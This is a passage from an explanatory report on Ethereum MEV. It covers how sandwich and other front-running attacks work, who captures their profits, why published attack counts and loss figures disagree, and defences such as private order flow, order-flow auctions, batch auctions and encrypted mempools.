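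Two builders dominate the market in 2026, Titan with 47.6% and BuilderNet with 26.0%, according to Duschang. The market was already concentrated between January 2024 and April 2025, when the three largest builders made 85.9% of all blocks, according to Mizrach and Yoshida's *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (2025). On the Herfindahl index, which sums the squared percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, the paper scores the builders at 3,186, compared with 1,245 for the miners just before validators replaced them. Beaverbuild, the largest builder in the 2024–2025 period, has since joined BuilderNet, a group of builders that share the transactions they receive. The market therefore looks more concentrated today if BuilderNet is counted as a single party than if it is counted as several.

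No change to the protocol in 2026 has altered how builders sell positions. A planned upgrade would write the hand-off between builder and validator into the protocol. This change would also guarantee the builder's payment and extend the time for spreading a block's contents from 2 seconds to about 9. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (April 2026) reported that this part of the upgrade was trickier than expected. After it arrives, builders will still choose the order of transactions and searchers will still bid against one another. According to *Glamsterdam*, the parties may also keep using relays for features that the protocol lacks.

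### Who ends up with the profit

In the earlier example, a pool holds 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH and charges a 0.3% fee, and a victim swaps 100,000 USDC with a tolerance of 1%. A sandwich attack on this swap gains 982 USDC. If gas costs 5 USDC, the attack is worth 977 USDC to any searcher that sees the swap, and every competent searcher calculates the same figure.

If one searcher plans to bid 500, a rival can bid 501, win and keep 476. The same argument applies to every higher bid until almost no profit is left. If bids must be whole numbers of USDC, both searchers bid 976, and one of them wins at random and keeps 1 USDC. More generally, Daian and colleagues show that when two bidders compete for a prize worth 1 and the smallest step between bids is ε, both bid 1 − ε and each expects to earn ε/2.

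The builder now has 976 USDC, and how much of it reaches the validator depends on the other builders. If they have received equally good bundles, they can make equally high offers, and the builder must pass on nearly everything. If only one builder has the bundles, it needs to offer just enough to beat blocks that lack them. In the table below, all amounts are in USDC, come from this one sandwich and leave out gas:

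| Who competes | Victim's shortfall | Searcher keeps | Builder keeps | Validator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One searcher, bidding 50; several builders | 950 | 927 | 1 | 49 |
| Several searchers; one builder has the bundles | 950 | 1 | 975 | 1 |
| Several searchers; several builders | 950 | 1 | 1 | 975 |

In every case, the victim receives 47.008 ETH instead of the quoted 47.483, a shortfall worth about 950 USDC at the outside price of 2,000 USDC per ETH. The attack earns slightly more than that because it also takes some of the next arbitrageur's profit. Competition ensures that the victim gets the worst price allowed, because a searcher that used only half of the victim's tolerance would gain about 490 USDC and couldn't match a bid of 976. Additional searchers therefore don't increase the loss on an order that someone was already going to exploit to the limit, but they do hurt users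 when they find orders that nobody was exploiting before.

Real searchers keep more than this example suggests, because they aren't identical. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) studies payments to builders. It was written for Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in Titan's parent company. For arbitrage between AMMs and conventional exchanges such as Binance, the paper uses an estimate that the average searcher pays builders about 90% of its profit. On the largest opportunities, the searcher may keep up to 30%. One trading firm, Wintermute, came to account for about 70% of that market after December 2025, and a searcher with few serious rivals can bid less. These figures are estimates because outsiders can see the payments but not the trades on the conventional exchange.

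Mizrach and Yoshida cite an estimate by the data company EigenPhi that 72% of the value extracted in January and February 2023 went to validators. In the public auctions of 2018, the median winner gave up about a third of its revenue. The two figures cover different strategies and periods, but they are consistent with the theory that sealed bids leave searchers with less. Validators have come to depend on this income. Mizrach and Yoshida find that fees from sandwich attacks alone cover nearly 9.6% of what builders pay validators.

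A searcher can avoid part of the auction by building its own blocks, since it then has no outside builder to pay. SCP, a trading firm associated with the builder Beaverbuild, and Wintermute together controlled more than 75% of the arbitrage market with conventional exchanges in 2025. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that SCP's share fell to about 5% after Beaverbuild moved to BuilderNet. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that owning a builder had been an advantage.

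### Displacement, insertion and suppression

Sandwich attacks are only one use of a purchased place in the block. *Transparent Dishonesty* (Eskandari, Moosavi and Clark, 2019) classifies front-running by what the attacker needs from the victim's transaction.

In a displacement attack, the attacker does what the victim was about to do before the victim can, and does not need the victim's transaction to execute afterwards. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (Torres et al., 2021) gives the example of a smart contract that pays a prize for solving a puzzle. The solver's transaction contains the solution, so an attacker can read it in the mempool, copy it and submit it with a higher fee.

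An insertion attack works only if the victim's transaction executes after the attacker has changed the conditions. Sandwich attacks are insertion attacks, but insertion doesn't require an AMM. If a buyer offers more for an asset than the cheapest seller is asking, an attacker can buy from that seller first and then offer the asset to the buyer at the price the buyer offered.

In a suppression attack, the attacker gains by delaying the victim's transaction, usually past some deadline. What happens to it afterwards doesn't matter.

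Attackers can also carry out displacement and suppression on a larger scale. For instance, when a company sells a limited number of tokens, an attacker can send many purchases at once and displace a large group of buyers.

### Bots that copy any profitable transaction

*Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020), the best-known account of displacement, describes an attempt to rescue tokens sent by mistake to one of Uniswap's own contracts. In August 2020 a user asked in an online support channel whether the tokens could be recovered. Robinson, a researcher at the investment firm Paradigm, realised that anyone could take them, because the contract had a function that paid out any such tokens it held to an address named by the caller. The tokens were worth about $12,000 and would go to whoever called the function first.

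Robinson knew that an open call might attract what Philip Daian had described to him as a "generalized frontrunner". Most arbitrage bots look for particular kinds of transaction, such as a trade on an exchange. A generalised front-runner tries all of them:

1. It takes a pending transaction and replaces the sender's address with its own wherever the address appears.
2. It runs the altered copy on its own version of the ledger.
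3. If its balance would rise by more than the fee, it sends the copy with a higher fee than the original.

To hide the rescue, Robinson and his helpers split it between two contracts. The first transaction had to unlock the second, so the second, which collected the money, would look worthless on its own. The plan depended on both going into the same block, but the second was delayed and reached the mempool after the first had executed, so simulating it showed the profit. A bot copied the valuable step from inside the transaction and took the money.

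A program of this kind doesn't need to understand what it copies. This one had no rule about stranded Uniswap tokens, and its author had probably never thought of them. It is still a bot by the definitions used here, since its rules are fixed, but those rules let it exploit opportunities that no one had foreseen. Bots on Ethereum could therefore do this before anyone connected a language model to a wallet. Copying fails, however, if the contract pays only a particular account, or if the solution to a puzzle is valid only for the person who submits it.

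### Filling blocks to keep others out

Each block has a limit on the total gas its transactions may use. An attacker can buy all of that gas by offering a higher price than anyone else, so other transactions have to wait. Torres and colleagues call this "block stuffing" and describe its use against lotteries, where the attacker buys a ticket and then fills several blocks so that nobody else can buy one.

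Fomo3D, one of the gambling programs that Eskandari and colleagues examined, was unusually exposed because each ticket purchase added time to a countdown, and the last person to buy before it reached zero won the main prize. In August 2018 the winner of the first round bought a ticket in the final minutes and then sent a stream of transactions with very high fees to unrelated contracts, where they used up gas and did nothing else. Other players' purchases stayed in the mempool until the countdown ended, and the winner received more than 10,000 ether.

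The cost of such an attack is the number of blocks times the gas limit times the price per unit of gas. A block then held about 8 million units, so filling one at 500 gwei cost 4 ether, and filling 20 would have cost only 80. Ethereum's 2021 fee rules made long attacks more expensive. Every completely full block now raises the base fee by 12.5%, which multiplies it more than tenfold over 20 blocks.

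A builder can keep a transaction out more cheaply, because it loses only the fee by omitting it. How long the delay lasts depends on the other builders. A builder with a 47.6% share, acting alone, would delay a transaction by about one block on average if all the others were willing to include it. Two builders with a combined 73.6% would delay it by nearly three blocks, or a little over half a minute. A delay of that length can make a trader miss a price, but it won't permanently keep out a user who keeps trying.

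In April 2026 the Ethereum Foundation announced that Ethereum's developers had chosen a remedy called FOCIL as the main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade planned after the current one. A group of validators would publish lists of pending transactions that the next block must include if there is room. FOCIL would limit a builder's power to exclude transactions, but the builder would still decide where in the block to put them.

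### A large loss without a front-run

Searchers can also profit from losses that these attacks did not cause. In March 2026 a user of the lending service Aave's website lost about $50 million on a single swap. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that the user had accepted a trade with very high slippage, and that a searcher paid a priority fee of $34 million to trade immediately afterwards. About two thirds of the user's loss therefore went to buying a position in the block.

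In the example pool, such a loss arises if a user swaps 2,000,000 USDC, as much as the pool already holds. Ignoring the fee, the formula pays out 500 ETH, which is worth only 1,000,000 USDC on other exchanges. The pool now holds 4,000,000 USDC and 500 ETH, so its price for a small trade is 8,000 USDC per ETH. An arbitrageur buys 500 ETH elsewhere for 1,000,000 USDC and sells it to the pool for 2,000,000, which brings the price back to 2,000. The arbitrageur's profit of 1,000,000 USDC equals the user's loss.

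The arbitrageur traded only after the swap was complete, so the user would have received the same 500 ETH without the arbitrageur, whereas the victim of a sandwich attack receives less because of the attacker. A tighter slippage tolerance would not have helped, because the quote already included the loss. The user could have avoided the loss only by refusing the quote, using a deeper pool, or splitting the order and giving the price time to recover between the parts.

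## How much sandwich attacks take, and from whom

In one month of early 2026, sandwich attacks on Ethereum cost traders about $1.4 million, compared with roughly $8 million in October 2024. In both months the attackers kept only 3% or 4% of what they took and spent the rest on getting their transactions into blocks. These figures are estimates, because the ledger doesn't record intentions and anyone counting sandwich attacks has to infer them from the pattern of trades. Published counts range from a few hundred attacks a day to more than 4,000.

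### Finding attacks in the ledger

A basic detector searches the completed swaps in each pool, block by block, for the three trades of a sandwich, the last of which sells about as much as the first bought.

It is hard to tell whether the first and third swaps belong to the same party. In *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2022), one of the earliest systematic measurements, Qin, Zhou and Gervais linked swaps that came from the same account or went to the same contract. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* still builds on this method but corrects for routers, which are contracts that many unrelated people trade through. Without the correction, two strangers' swaps can look like the two halves of an attack.

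Detectors with strict rules miss some sandwich attacks. According to *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance*, some detectors ignore pairs of trades whose amounts differ by more than 1%, and several find only attacks whose three transactions are adjacent. These detectors also miss attacks with several victims or several front-runs. In an undated research note, *The State of Sandwich Attacks*, Flashbots (the organisation behind MEV-Boost) links a drop in detections to a new version of jaredfromsubway.eth's contract, which relies more on third parties' trades to move prices. If that is right, standard counts understate the activity of jaredfromsubway.eth, the largest operator.

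Loose detection rules count ordinary trading as sandwich attacks. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* found 50,952 sandwich-shaped patterns between January and September 2025 on Base, a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. Base has no public mempool, so outsiders can't normally see pending orders. The first and last trades were within 10% of each other in size in only 14% of the patterns, and the median pattern lost $2.23 after gas. Across the five networks in the study, about 95% of the patterns failed basic checks of this kind. Many came from very busy trading programs. One averaged about 2.5 million transactions a day, so some of its trades would fall on either side of a stranger's by chance.

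One of the study's checks is doubtful. It takes the weak correlation between the sizes of attackers' and victims' trades as a sign of false detections. But correct detections could show the same weak correlation, because the size of a front-run limited by the victim's slippage tolerance hardly depends on the size of the victim's trade.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Base by examining each program's whole trading record. It counts a program as a sandwich bot only if the program made at least 100 sandwiches, profited from at least 60% of them, and used at least 25% of its swaps for them. By this test, Base had 239 attacks in the same nine months. All of them spanned more than one block, so none could have been among the 50,952 patterns, each of which fell within a single block. From July 2023 to June 2026, the paper counts 1,889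 attacks on Base, with a combined profit of $2,416 after fees.

On Ethereum, the count depends heavily on what share of a bot's swaps must be sandwiches for the bot to be included. With a threshold of a quarter, Heimbach and colleagues count 1,786,785 attacks on publicly visible transactions over those three years. Raising the threshold to a third would reduce the count to about 760,000, mainly because it would exclude the largest bot, which made 985,291 sandwiches but used only 29% of its swaps for them. Lowering the threshold to 10% would increase the count to 2.74 million.

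### Why two counts differ by a factor of 17

The roughly 70% share that Torpey reported for jaredfromsubway.eth comes from EigenPhi data for November 2024 to October 2025. The dataset contains more than 95,000 attacks on Ethereum, with an average profit of about three dollars. That is about 260 attacks a day, or one for every 28 blocks. Mizrach and Yoshida, also using EigenPhi data, report more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024, or more than one for every two blocks. They revised their paper in September 2026, but its sandwich data end in October 2024.

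Sandwiching became less common, but not nearly fast enough to explain the gap. Mizrach and Yoshida count 124,946 attacks in October 2024, more than the smaller dataset contains for the whole of the following year. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025), which uses labels from another provider, ZeroMEV, finds 86,906 sandwiched transactions from the public mempool in November 2024 and 50,980 in December. Together, these two months exceed the smaller dataset's twelve-month total by almost half, although they count victims rather than attacks, and one attack can have several victims.

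EigenPhi's later figures are also much higher. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 article on Flashbots' forum, quotes the company's public dashboard, which showed $4.749 million in profits over a 30-day period that includes 9 to 11 March 2026. The average profit was about $76 per attack, which implies some 62,000 attacks.

The 95,000 attacks are therefore almost certainly a sample or a selection. They may still be typical, since their average profit of about three dollars is close to the $2.70 that Mizrach and Yoshida's figures give for October 2024. Sandwiching fell from about 4,400 attacks a day to about 2,100 in early 2026, which seems to explain a factor of roughly two in the difference between the two counts. Incomplete coverage would then explain the remaining factor of eight. Differences in definition probably matter less because both counts come from EigenPhi, although the company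 may have changed its rules between them.

| Source | Period | Attacks per day on Ethereum | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrach and Yoshida | October 2022 to September 2024 | more than 4,400 | EigenPhi's detections |
| Mizrach and Yoshida | October 2024 | about 4,030 | EigenPhi's detections |
| EigenPhi dataset | November 2024 to October 2025 | about 260 | probably a sample or selection |
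| *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* | 30 days around March 2026 | about 2,100 (implied) | EigenPhi's public dashboard |
| Heimbach and colleagues | July 2023 to June 2026 | about 1,630 | persistent bots attacking public transactions |

Heimbach and colleagues' average is lower than EigenPhi's even though it includes the busy months of 2023 and 2024. They exclude occasional attackers and any victim whose transaction they couldn't confirm was public.

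### A reported loss of $1.79 million

Even a correct count can come with badly wrong dollar figures. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines the three most profitable attacks on EigenPhi's dashboard, which together accounted for 99% of reported profits and 78% of reported user losses. In one of them, on 11 March 2026, a user had supposedly lost $1.79 million while buying an obscure token called NSWP. The article reconstructs the trades:

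1. The attacker paid 9.6481 WETH for NSWP. The transaction's records showed 74,009 tokens.
2. The victim paid 0.0006897 ETH, worth $1.44, and received less than a millionth of a token.
3. The attacker sold its tokens for 9.6487 WETH. Its gain was worth $1.22, and gas cost another $1.22.

The victim lost at most $1.44 and the attacker earned nothing.

The much larger figure arose because NSWP's contract takes a 90% fee on every trade. Of the 74,009 tokens, only about 7,400 reached the attacker, and when it sold those, only about 740 reached the pool. The dashboard missed the first deduction, so it credited the attacker with about 66,600 leftover tokens that didn't exist. It included the second, so it based the token's price on the 740 tokens that had apparently sold for 9.6487 WETH, or about $27 each. Multiplying the leftover tokens by that price gives roughly $1.8 million.

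The other two cases involved similar errors. In one, a tiny final trade implied a price of almost $5 billion for a single token, and the dashboard used that price to value the attacker's remaining tokens at $2.36 million. The two victims lost at most about $113. In the other, the dashboard missed most of the attacker's final sale and reported a profit of $545,000 from an attack on a $4 swap.

Correcting these three cases lowers the average profit from about $76 per attack to less than $1, and the average loss per victim's trade from about $98 to $22. The number of attacks stays the same. Smaller errors may remain, since the article checks only these three cases.

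Older totals may have the same problem. Mizrach and Yoshida cite an EigenPhi estimate of $81 million in net profits from the end of November 2022 to October 2024. At 4,400 attacks a day, that is about $26 per attack, ten times the average for October 2024. Attacks may have been more lucrative in 2023, or a few mispriced tokens may have inflated the total.

### What victims lose and what attackers keep

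A victim's loss, an attacker's revenue and an attacker's profit are three different amounts. Mizrach and Yoshida give an example from 10 May 2025, in which a trader spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO just after the attacker had spent 1.59 ETH on it. The trader received 157 million RATO, about 10 million fewer than they would have received at the attacker's price, a shortfall worth roughly $115. The attacker took in $128.34 more than it had spent, paid $124.03 in gas and exchange fees, and kept $4.32.

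The victim's loss should be measured against the price they would have paid with no attacker present, which depends on the victim's own effect on the pool. A common shortcut is to compare the victim's price with the attacker's, but this understates the loss when the attacker's trade is larger than the victim's, as it was here, and overstates it when the victim's trade is larger. In the earlier example of a swap of 100,000 USDC with a tolerance of 1% and no pool fee, the victim loses 0.48 ETH, but the shortcut gives 2.6 ETH.

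Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that victims lost $11.34 million in October 2024. They calculated this by multiplying another study's average monthly loss of 4,500 ether, from May 2020 to September 2022, by the price of ether in October 2024. Their own figures for that month suggest a somewhat lower loss. Attackers spent $7.89 million on transaction fees, about 23 times their net profit of $337,279, so they took about $8.2 million from victims and other traders.

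The corrected figures for early 2026 show an equally thin margin on a smaller scale. Victims lost an average of $22 in each of about 62,000 attacks, or around $1.4 million in total. The attackers spent $1.404 million on costs and made about $50,000 in profit.

### Solana

Sandwich attacks have wider margins on Solana, a separate blockchain with low fees and fast blocks. Heimbach and colleagues count 28.0 million attacks there between July 2023 and June 2026. The attackers gained $383.4 million and paid 10% of it in fees, which left them $345.2 million.

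Solana has no public mempool by design, so fewer attackers can see any given order and bid against each other for it. Attackers have to see orders through private channels, though for a time Jito, which develops the software that most of Solana's validators run, gave searchers a public view of pending transactions. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day just before Jito withdrew this view in March 2024. There were still about 20,000 a day after October 2025.

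The Solana count also depends on the detector. If Heimbach and colleagues had required sandwiches to make up 60% of a bot's swaps instead of 25%, they would have counted 15.6 million. In 36% of the attacks, the bot's swaps enclose trades from more than one apparent victim, and some of those trades may have been there by chance.

A narrower study, *Quantifying the Threat of Sandwiching MEV on Jito* (Gerzon, Weintraub and colleagues, 2025), measured victims' losses in bundles of exactly three transactions, collected from Jito between February and June 2025. It found 521,903 attacks. In the 72% that involved SOL, Solana's own currency, victims lost $7.7 million and attackers gained $9.7 million. The median loss was about $5 and the average about $20. The researchers call these figures a lower bound because they left out other kinds of attack, but they estimated losses from the attacker's price,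 so the estimate for any one trade could be too high or too low.

Gerzon and colleagues saw attacks fall from more than 15,000 a day to about 1,000 over the four months, and suggest that users' defensive measures may be part of the reason. Heimbach and colleagues' data point to another explanation. They found about 26,000 attacks a day between February and October 2025, 79% of them spread over several blocks. Attackers had largely switched to this method, which a detector that checks only inside bundles misses.

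### One dominant operator and many small victims

By more than one measure, a single operator dominates sandwich attacks on Ethereum. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that jaredfromsubway.eth paid between 70% and 85% of all priority fees from sandwich attacks over the past few years. Heimbach and colleagues counted attacks on public transactions and found that one bot, whose operator they don't name, made 55% of them. The other 194 bots made the rest.

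Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute jaredfromsubway.eth's long dominance partly to its large stock of tokens and the economies of scale this provides. Smaller rivals have entered and left quickly. In mid-2026, a newcomer with an address beginning 0x01FD reached about 20% of sandwich priority fees and held on for several weeks. During that time, jaredfromsubway.eth's priority fees per dollar traded rose to about three times their level four weeks earlier. Rosenmayr and Samadi suspect a bidding war. Their data end before thieves drained the bot's main contract, so the data don't show whether it kept its lead afterward.

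One firm dominates sandwich attacks, but its margins are thin because it has to outbid rivals for each victim in a sealed auction. It makes a profit of three dollars or less per attack, so the business is worthwhile only at high volume, which favours an operator that has already built the software and holds the tokens.

The victims are mostly people making fairly small trades through the public mempool. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports that about 85% of trades on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, and 95% of the volume, bypass that mempool, so the average public trade is less than a third the size of the average private one. The corrected losses come to about 4 cents per $1,000 of all trading. If nearly all the victims traded publicly, public traders lost an average of about 74 cents per $1,000, though most lost nothing and a few lost much more.

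Several of the examples involve shallow pools. Judging by the prices in the RATO attack, the pool held only about 39 ETH, so the trader's 0.83 ETH was enough to move the price noticeably. On Solana, victims are concentrated among users of a few trading applications. Axiom users made up 41.4% of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and more than 37% in later quarters, at least 13 times their share of swaps. Counting only attacks with a single victim roughly halves that ratio. Heimbach and colleagues suggest that part of the excess arises because these applications handle more trades in obscure tokens with shallow pools.

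## Hiding orders and changing how trades are matched

Traders on Ethereum can sharply reduce their risk of a sandwich attack by keeping their orders out of the public mempool, but they then have to trust the intermediaries that handle those orders. Researchers counted nearly 3,000 sandwich attacks in the last two months of 2024 on orders that had apparently been sent privately. Other defences either let a searcher see the order but remove the advantage of being placed next to it, or hide the order's contents until it is too late to trade ahead of it.

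### Private order flow

A trader can send orders privately by changing one wallet setting, the address of the computer that receives signed transactions. A private service at that address sends each transaction directly to one or more builders, so the public, including searchers watching the mempool, first sees it in a finished block. The service and those builders can still read the whole order, including the minimum the trader will accept.

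*Sandwiched and Silent*, by Davide Mancino and Davide Rezzoli, followed 36,205 users after their first sandwich attack on a public transaction, using data from November 2024 to February 2025. Within 60 days, 13,473 of them (37.2%, or 39.5% of those who stayed active) had sent a transaction privately for the first time. About 54% of users switched after a seventh attack. Few stopped trading, with the paper giving both 6% and 7.5% as the share who sent nothing more within 60 days of the first attack. Many of the others were active again the same day.

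Mancino and Rezzoli interpret the rising share as learning, but other explanations fit too. Private transactions grew from 31.8% to 50.1% of all Ethereum transactions over the same four months, and they give no switching rate for traders who were never attacked. Users who were attacked many times also trade more, so they have more chances to try a private route in any 60 days. Those who switched had lost almost the same amount as those who didn't. Some may have switched only because their wallet changed its default.

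For November and December 2024, the paper confirms 2,932 attacks on 3,126 private transactions. Victims lost $409,237 and attackers made $293,786. The median loss was about $27. The largest profit, $37,965, is nearly fourteen times the largest loss. Either the attacker who made it also profited from someone other than the victim, or one of the valuations is wrong.

Mancino and Rezzoli rightly conclude that private routing doesn't reliably protect users, but their counts also show how much it helps. In those two months, attackers sandwiched about 1 in 30 public swaps and about 1 in 2,800 private ones. Even if all 19,813 private transactions that the paper's data provider labelled as victims had been sandwiched, the private rate would be only 1 in 440. These rates somewhat overstate the benefit of private routing, because many private swaps come from professional traders who leave attackers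 little margin.

### How a private order can leak

The simplest way for a private order to leak is through a dishonest recipient. A builder can sandwich the order itself or show it to a favoured searcher, and a service that sends orders to several builders gives more parties the chance to do this. Some services also send an order to the public mempool if no builder has included it after a while. An order can also become public by accident when the network discards a block that contained it and the transaction has to wait for another.

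Mancino and Rezzoli found that discarded blocks could explain only eight of the 3,126 cases. They suspect that someone has compromised the private channels or is colluding with attackers, partly because one bot made 65% of the private attacks. The block explorer Etherscan links the bot's address to jaredfromsubway.eth.

A less alarming possibility is that some or all of the "private" transactions were public. The study calls a transaction private if a particular set of monitoring computers didn't see it in the mempool. If those computers missed 2.5% of the publicly visible victims, that would account for every "private" victim. In that case, the largest public attacker should also lead the private count with a similar share. The bot jaredfromsubway.eth made roughly 70% of all sandwich attacks in the year from November 2024. The paper calls its counts lower bounds, but missed public transactions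 would make them too high.

Some private orders probably leak, however. In spring 2026 The MEV Letter, a weekly digest on Flashbots' forum, pointed to an analysis by the researcher @dataalways of an evasive bot that sandwiches users of private mempools. Reputation discourages builders from taking part, since customers may switch to a rival if a builder exploits their orders. But a user who receives a poor price usually can't tell whether someone leaked the order, or who did.

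Private order flow also affects people who don't use it. *EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026), a proposal to change Ethereum's rules, argues that private order flow replaces open access with private deals and entrenches the builders that already receive the most orders. A user who relies on one intermediary is also exposed to its outages and blacklists.

### Auctions that return money to the user

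An order-flow auction sells the right to trade immediately after a user's order and gives the user part of the price. The user sends the order to the auction's operator. The operator shows searchers some of the order's details, such as the tokens but not the amount, and they bid to back-run it. The operator then sends the order and the winning back-run to builders as a bundle, with nothing in front of the user's trade. MEV Blocker, one such auction that opened in 2023, promised users 90% of the winning bid.

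The refund can be much larger than the loss from a sandwich attack. In the earlier example without a pool fee, the arbitrage after a swap of 100,000 USDC is worth 4,762 USDC. If several searchers compete, the winner bids nearly all of that, and the user, who receives 90% of the bid, gets up to 4,286 USDC. If only one searcher takes part and bids 50 USDC, the user gets 45 USDC.

In the auction, an attacker can't place a trade ahead of the order, as long as the operator and the builders follow the rules. Searchers bid more when the operator reveals more about the order, but those details could also help a dishonest searcher trade ahead of it through another channel.

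### First-come ordering and private sequencers

Base is a layer-2 network, meaning it is built on top of Ethereum. On most layer-2 networks, users send their orders to a sequencer, a single computer that one company runs and that has no public mempool. If the sequencer also executes orders as they arrive, searchers learn of an order too late to get in front of it. This largely explains why Heimbach and colleagues found only 1,889 sandwich attacks on Base in three years.

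First-come ordering rewards speed instead of payment. Research summarised in *Sandwiched and Silent* finds that bots on networks that use it rely more on sending the same transaction many times than on offering higher fees, and that swaps make up more than 80% of failed transactions on the major layer-2 networks. In April 2025, Arbitrum, one of the largest layer-2 networks, began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start over everyone else.

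Orders sent from Ethereum to a layer-2 network are still visible in advance, because anyone can read them on Ethereum before they take effect on the layer-2 network. According to the same summary, sandwich attacks on these orders are feasible, and simulations on past data show that they would have been profitable. The company running the sequencer sees every order and could exploit all of them, and users have only its word, its reputation and the law to rely on.

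### Operators that act against attackers

Attackers on Solana adapted when operators acted against them. Jito closed its public view of pending transactions, and later, in June 2024, the Solana Foundation stopped lending its stake to some validators that had taken part in sandwich attacks. The attacks continued after both steps. The remaining attackers had private sources for the orders, and most came to spread their trades over several blocks.

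In 2025, the main builders and validators on BNB Chain, a blockchain similar in design to Ethereum, agreed to reject bundles that contained a sandwich attack. The chain's developers reported that sandwich attacks then fell by about 95%. The developers have an interest in a good result, and a count that looks for all three trades in one block would miss attacks split across blocks, the kind that became common on Solana. A large fall is still plausible, because an attacker without a bundle again risks buying tokens without the victim's trade following.

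Such a filter works only if nearly everyone who builds blocks applies it, because searchers take their bundles to whoever still accepts them. It is therefore easiest to enforce where a few parties control the order of transactions, but those parties could also agree to reject any other kind of transaction.

### One price for the whole batch

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time and executes them together at a single price, so traders gain nothing by getting their orders in just before or after someone else's.

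Take the earlier sandwich attack on a swap of 100,000 USDC, with a tolerance of 1% and no pool fee. All prices below are averages in USDC per ETH:

| Order | One after another | In one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys 5.13 ETH | 2,010 | 2,100 |
| Victim spends 100,000 USDC | 2,121 | 2,100 |
| Attacker sells 5.13 ETH | 2,215 | 2,100 |
| Attacker's gain | 1,049 USDC | 0 |

In the batch, the attacker's purchase and sale cancel out, so only the victim's order reaches the pool, and the victim gets the full quote of 47.62 ETH. The attacker buys and sells at the same price, so any fee turns the attempt into a loss. The sequence in which the three orders arrived doesn't affect the result.

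Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed batch auctions for stock exchanges in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), held every tenth of a second, for example. They studied a simple arbitrage between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500 index. As traders competed to be faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. In a batch auction, traders who react within the same tenth of a second are treated as arriving together, so they have to compete by offering a better price.

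A batch protects orders only from trades in the same batch. An attacker who knows that a large purchase is coming in the next batch can buy in this one and sell in the next. A trader who can see other orders can also get a better price within a batch. Suppose a buyer wants 10 ETH and will pay up to 2,020 USDC each, and the only seller would accept 1,980. If the exchange sets the price halfway between, they trade at 2,000. A seller who could see the buyer's limit would ask for 2,020, and the buyer would pay 200 USDC more in total. Budish, Cramton and Shim's design therefore keeps orders sealed until the auction.

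### Solvers

CoW Protocol runs batch auctions on Ethereum. A user signs an order that states the tokens, the amount and the least the user will accept, and sends it to the protocol's order book instead of the mempool. Trading firms called solvers then compete to execute the orders. A solver can match buyers directly with sellers and trade the rest on AMMs or from its own holdings. The protocol favours the solutions that give users the most above their minimums, and the winning solver sends the trades to the blockchain.

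Solvers see every order and its limit, so they know as much as a searcher reading the mempool. They cannot pay the user less than the minimum in the signed order, but the user depends mainly on competition between solvers to get more than that. Suppose the victim from the table sends the same order to CoW Protocol, and ETH trades at 2,000 USDC elsewhere. A solver with no rivals could buy 50 ETH for the 100,000 USDC, give the user the minimum of 47.14, and keep 2.86 ETH. That is worth 5,714 USDC, the same amount the optimal attacker earned in the machine-checked proof. With a rival, the solver would have to offer close to 50 ETH to win, and the user would get more than the pool's original quote.

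Competition between solvers helps the user because this auction rewards whoever pays the user most, whereas competition between searchers pushes the victim down to the minimum price they will accept. If solvers collude, or only one can handle an unusual token, the user gets a price near that minimum. CoW Protocol requires solvers to post a deposit, which it can use to compensate users when solvers break its rules, but it is hard to prove that a price was merely mediocre.

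The solver's own trades on AMMs also go into an ordinary block, so a searcher can sandwich them if the solver sends them publicly with a loose slippage tolerance.

### Encrypted mempools

An encrypted mempool lets everyone see that an order exists but not what it contains. The most developed proposal for Ethereum is LUCID, which Elowsson, Florentine and Ma describe in *EIP-8184*. An order would pass through four steps:

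1. The sender encrypts the order and publishes it with a "ticket", which shows the fee and the computing work it may use but not the trade.
2. A builder lists the sealed order in its bid for the next block. Once the validator accepts the bid, the order's place among the other sealed orders is final.
3. The sender, or a "key publisher" acting for the sender, releases the key. A committee of validators votes on whether it arrived in time.
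4. The following block has to begin with the decrypted orders, in the sequence already set.

Nobody can read a sealed order until it is too late to insert a trade ahead of it. Sealed orders would be able to use up to one eighth of each block's capacity. The sender waits about one block longer for the trade, and the price may move during that time.

Luhn (2025) makes a similar proposal in *EIP-8105* that relies on outside "key providers". Users have to trust their provider not to release the key too early, which would let others front-run the order, or too late, in which case the order fails and the user still pays the fee. They also need some trust in the providers of any sealed orders ahead of theirs, because such a provider could wait for the later keys, read those orders, and then decide whether to release its own key. In a forum discussion of the plan, *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool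 EIP*, one participant pointed out that a provider could also place its own sealed purchase and reveal it only if the price had risen.

LUCID's senders have the same option. *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* explains that an attacker can guess what a sealed order contains, place a sealed purchase in front of it, and reveal the purchase only if the guess is right. With k such orders, the attacker can prepare for 2ᵏ different outcomes.

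LUCID discourages this with a penalty for orders that stay sealed. If an attacker would gain g from a correct guess and is right with probability p, the attempt is unprofitable only when the penalty exceeds

g · p / (1 − p).

If a sandwich attack would earn 977 USDC and the attacker's guess about the order is right one time in five, the penalty has to be above 244 USDC to make the attack unprofitable on average. Sealed orders execute from the highest offered fee to the lowest, so a victim who offers that much forces an attacker who wants to trade first to risk at least the same amount. After revealing the order, the victim would get back all but about 2 USDC. But to choose the amount, the victim has to estimate how easily a stranger could guess the order, and few people could do that.

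The ticket comes from a visible address. An attacker who can link that address to a known trader can use the trader's past orders to guess what the sealed order contains. To prevent this, users would need a fresh, unconnected address for each sealed order, which is awkward because the address must first receive money for the fee.

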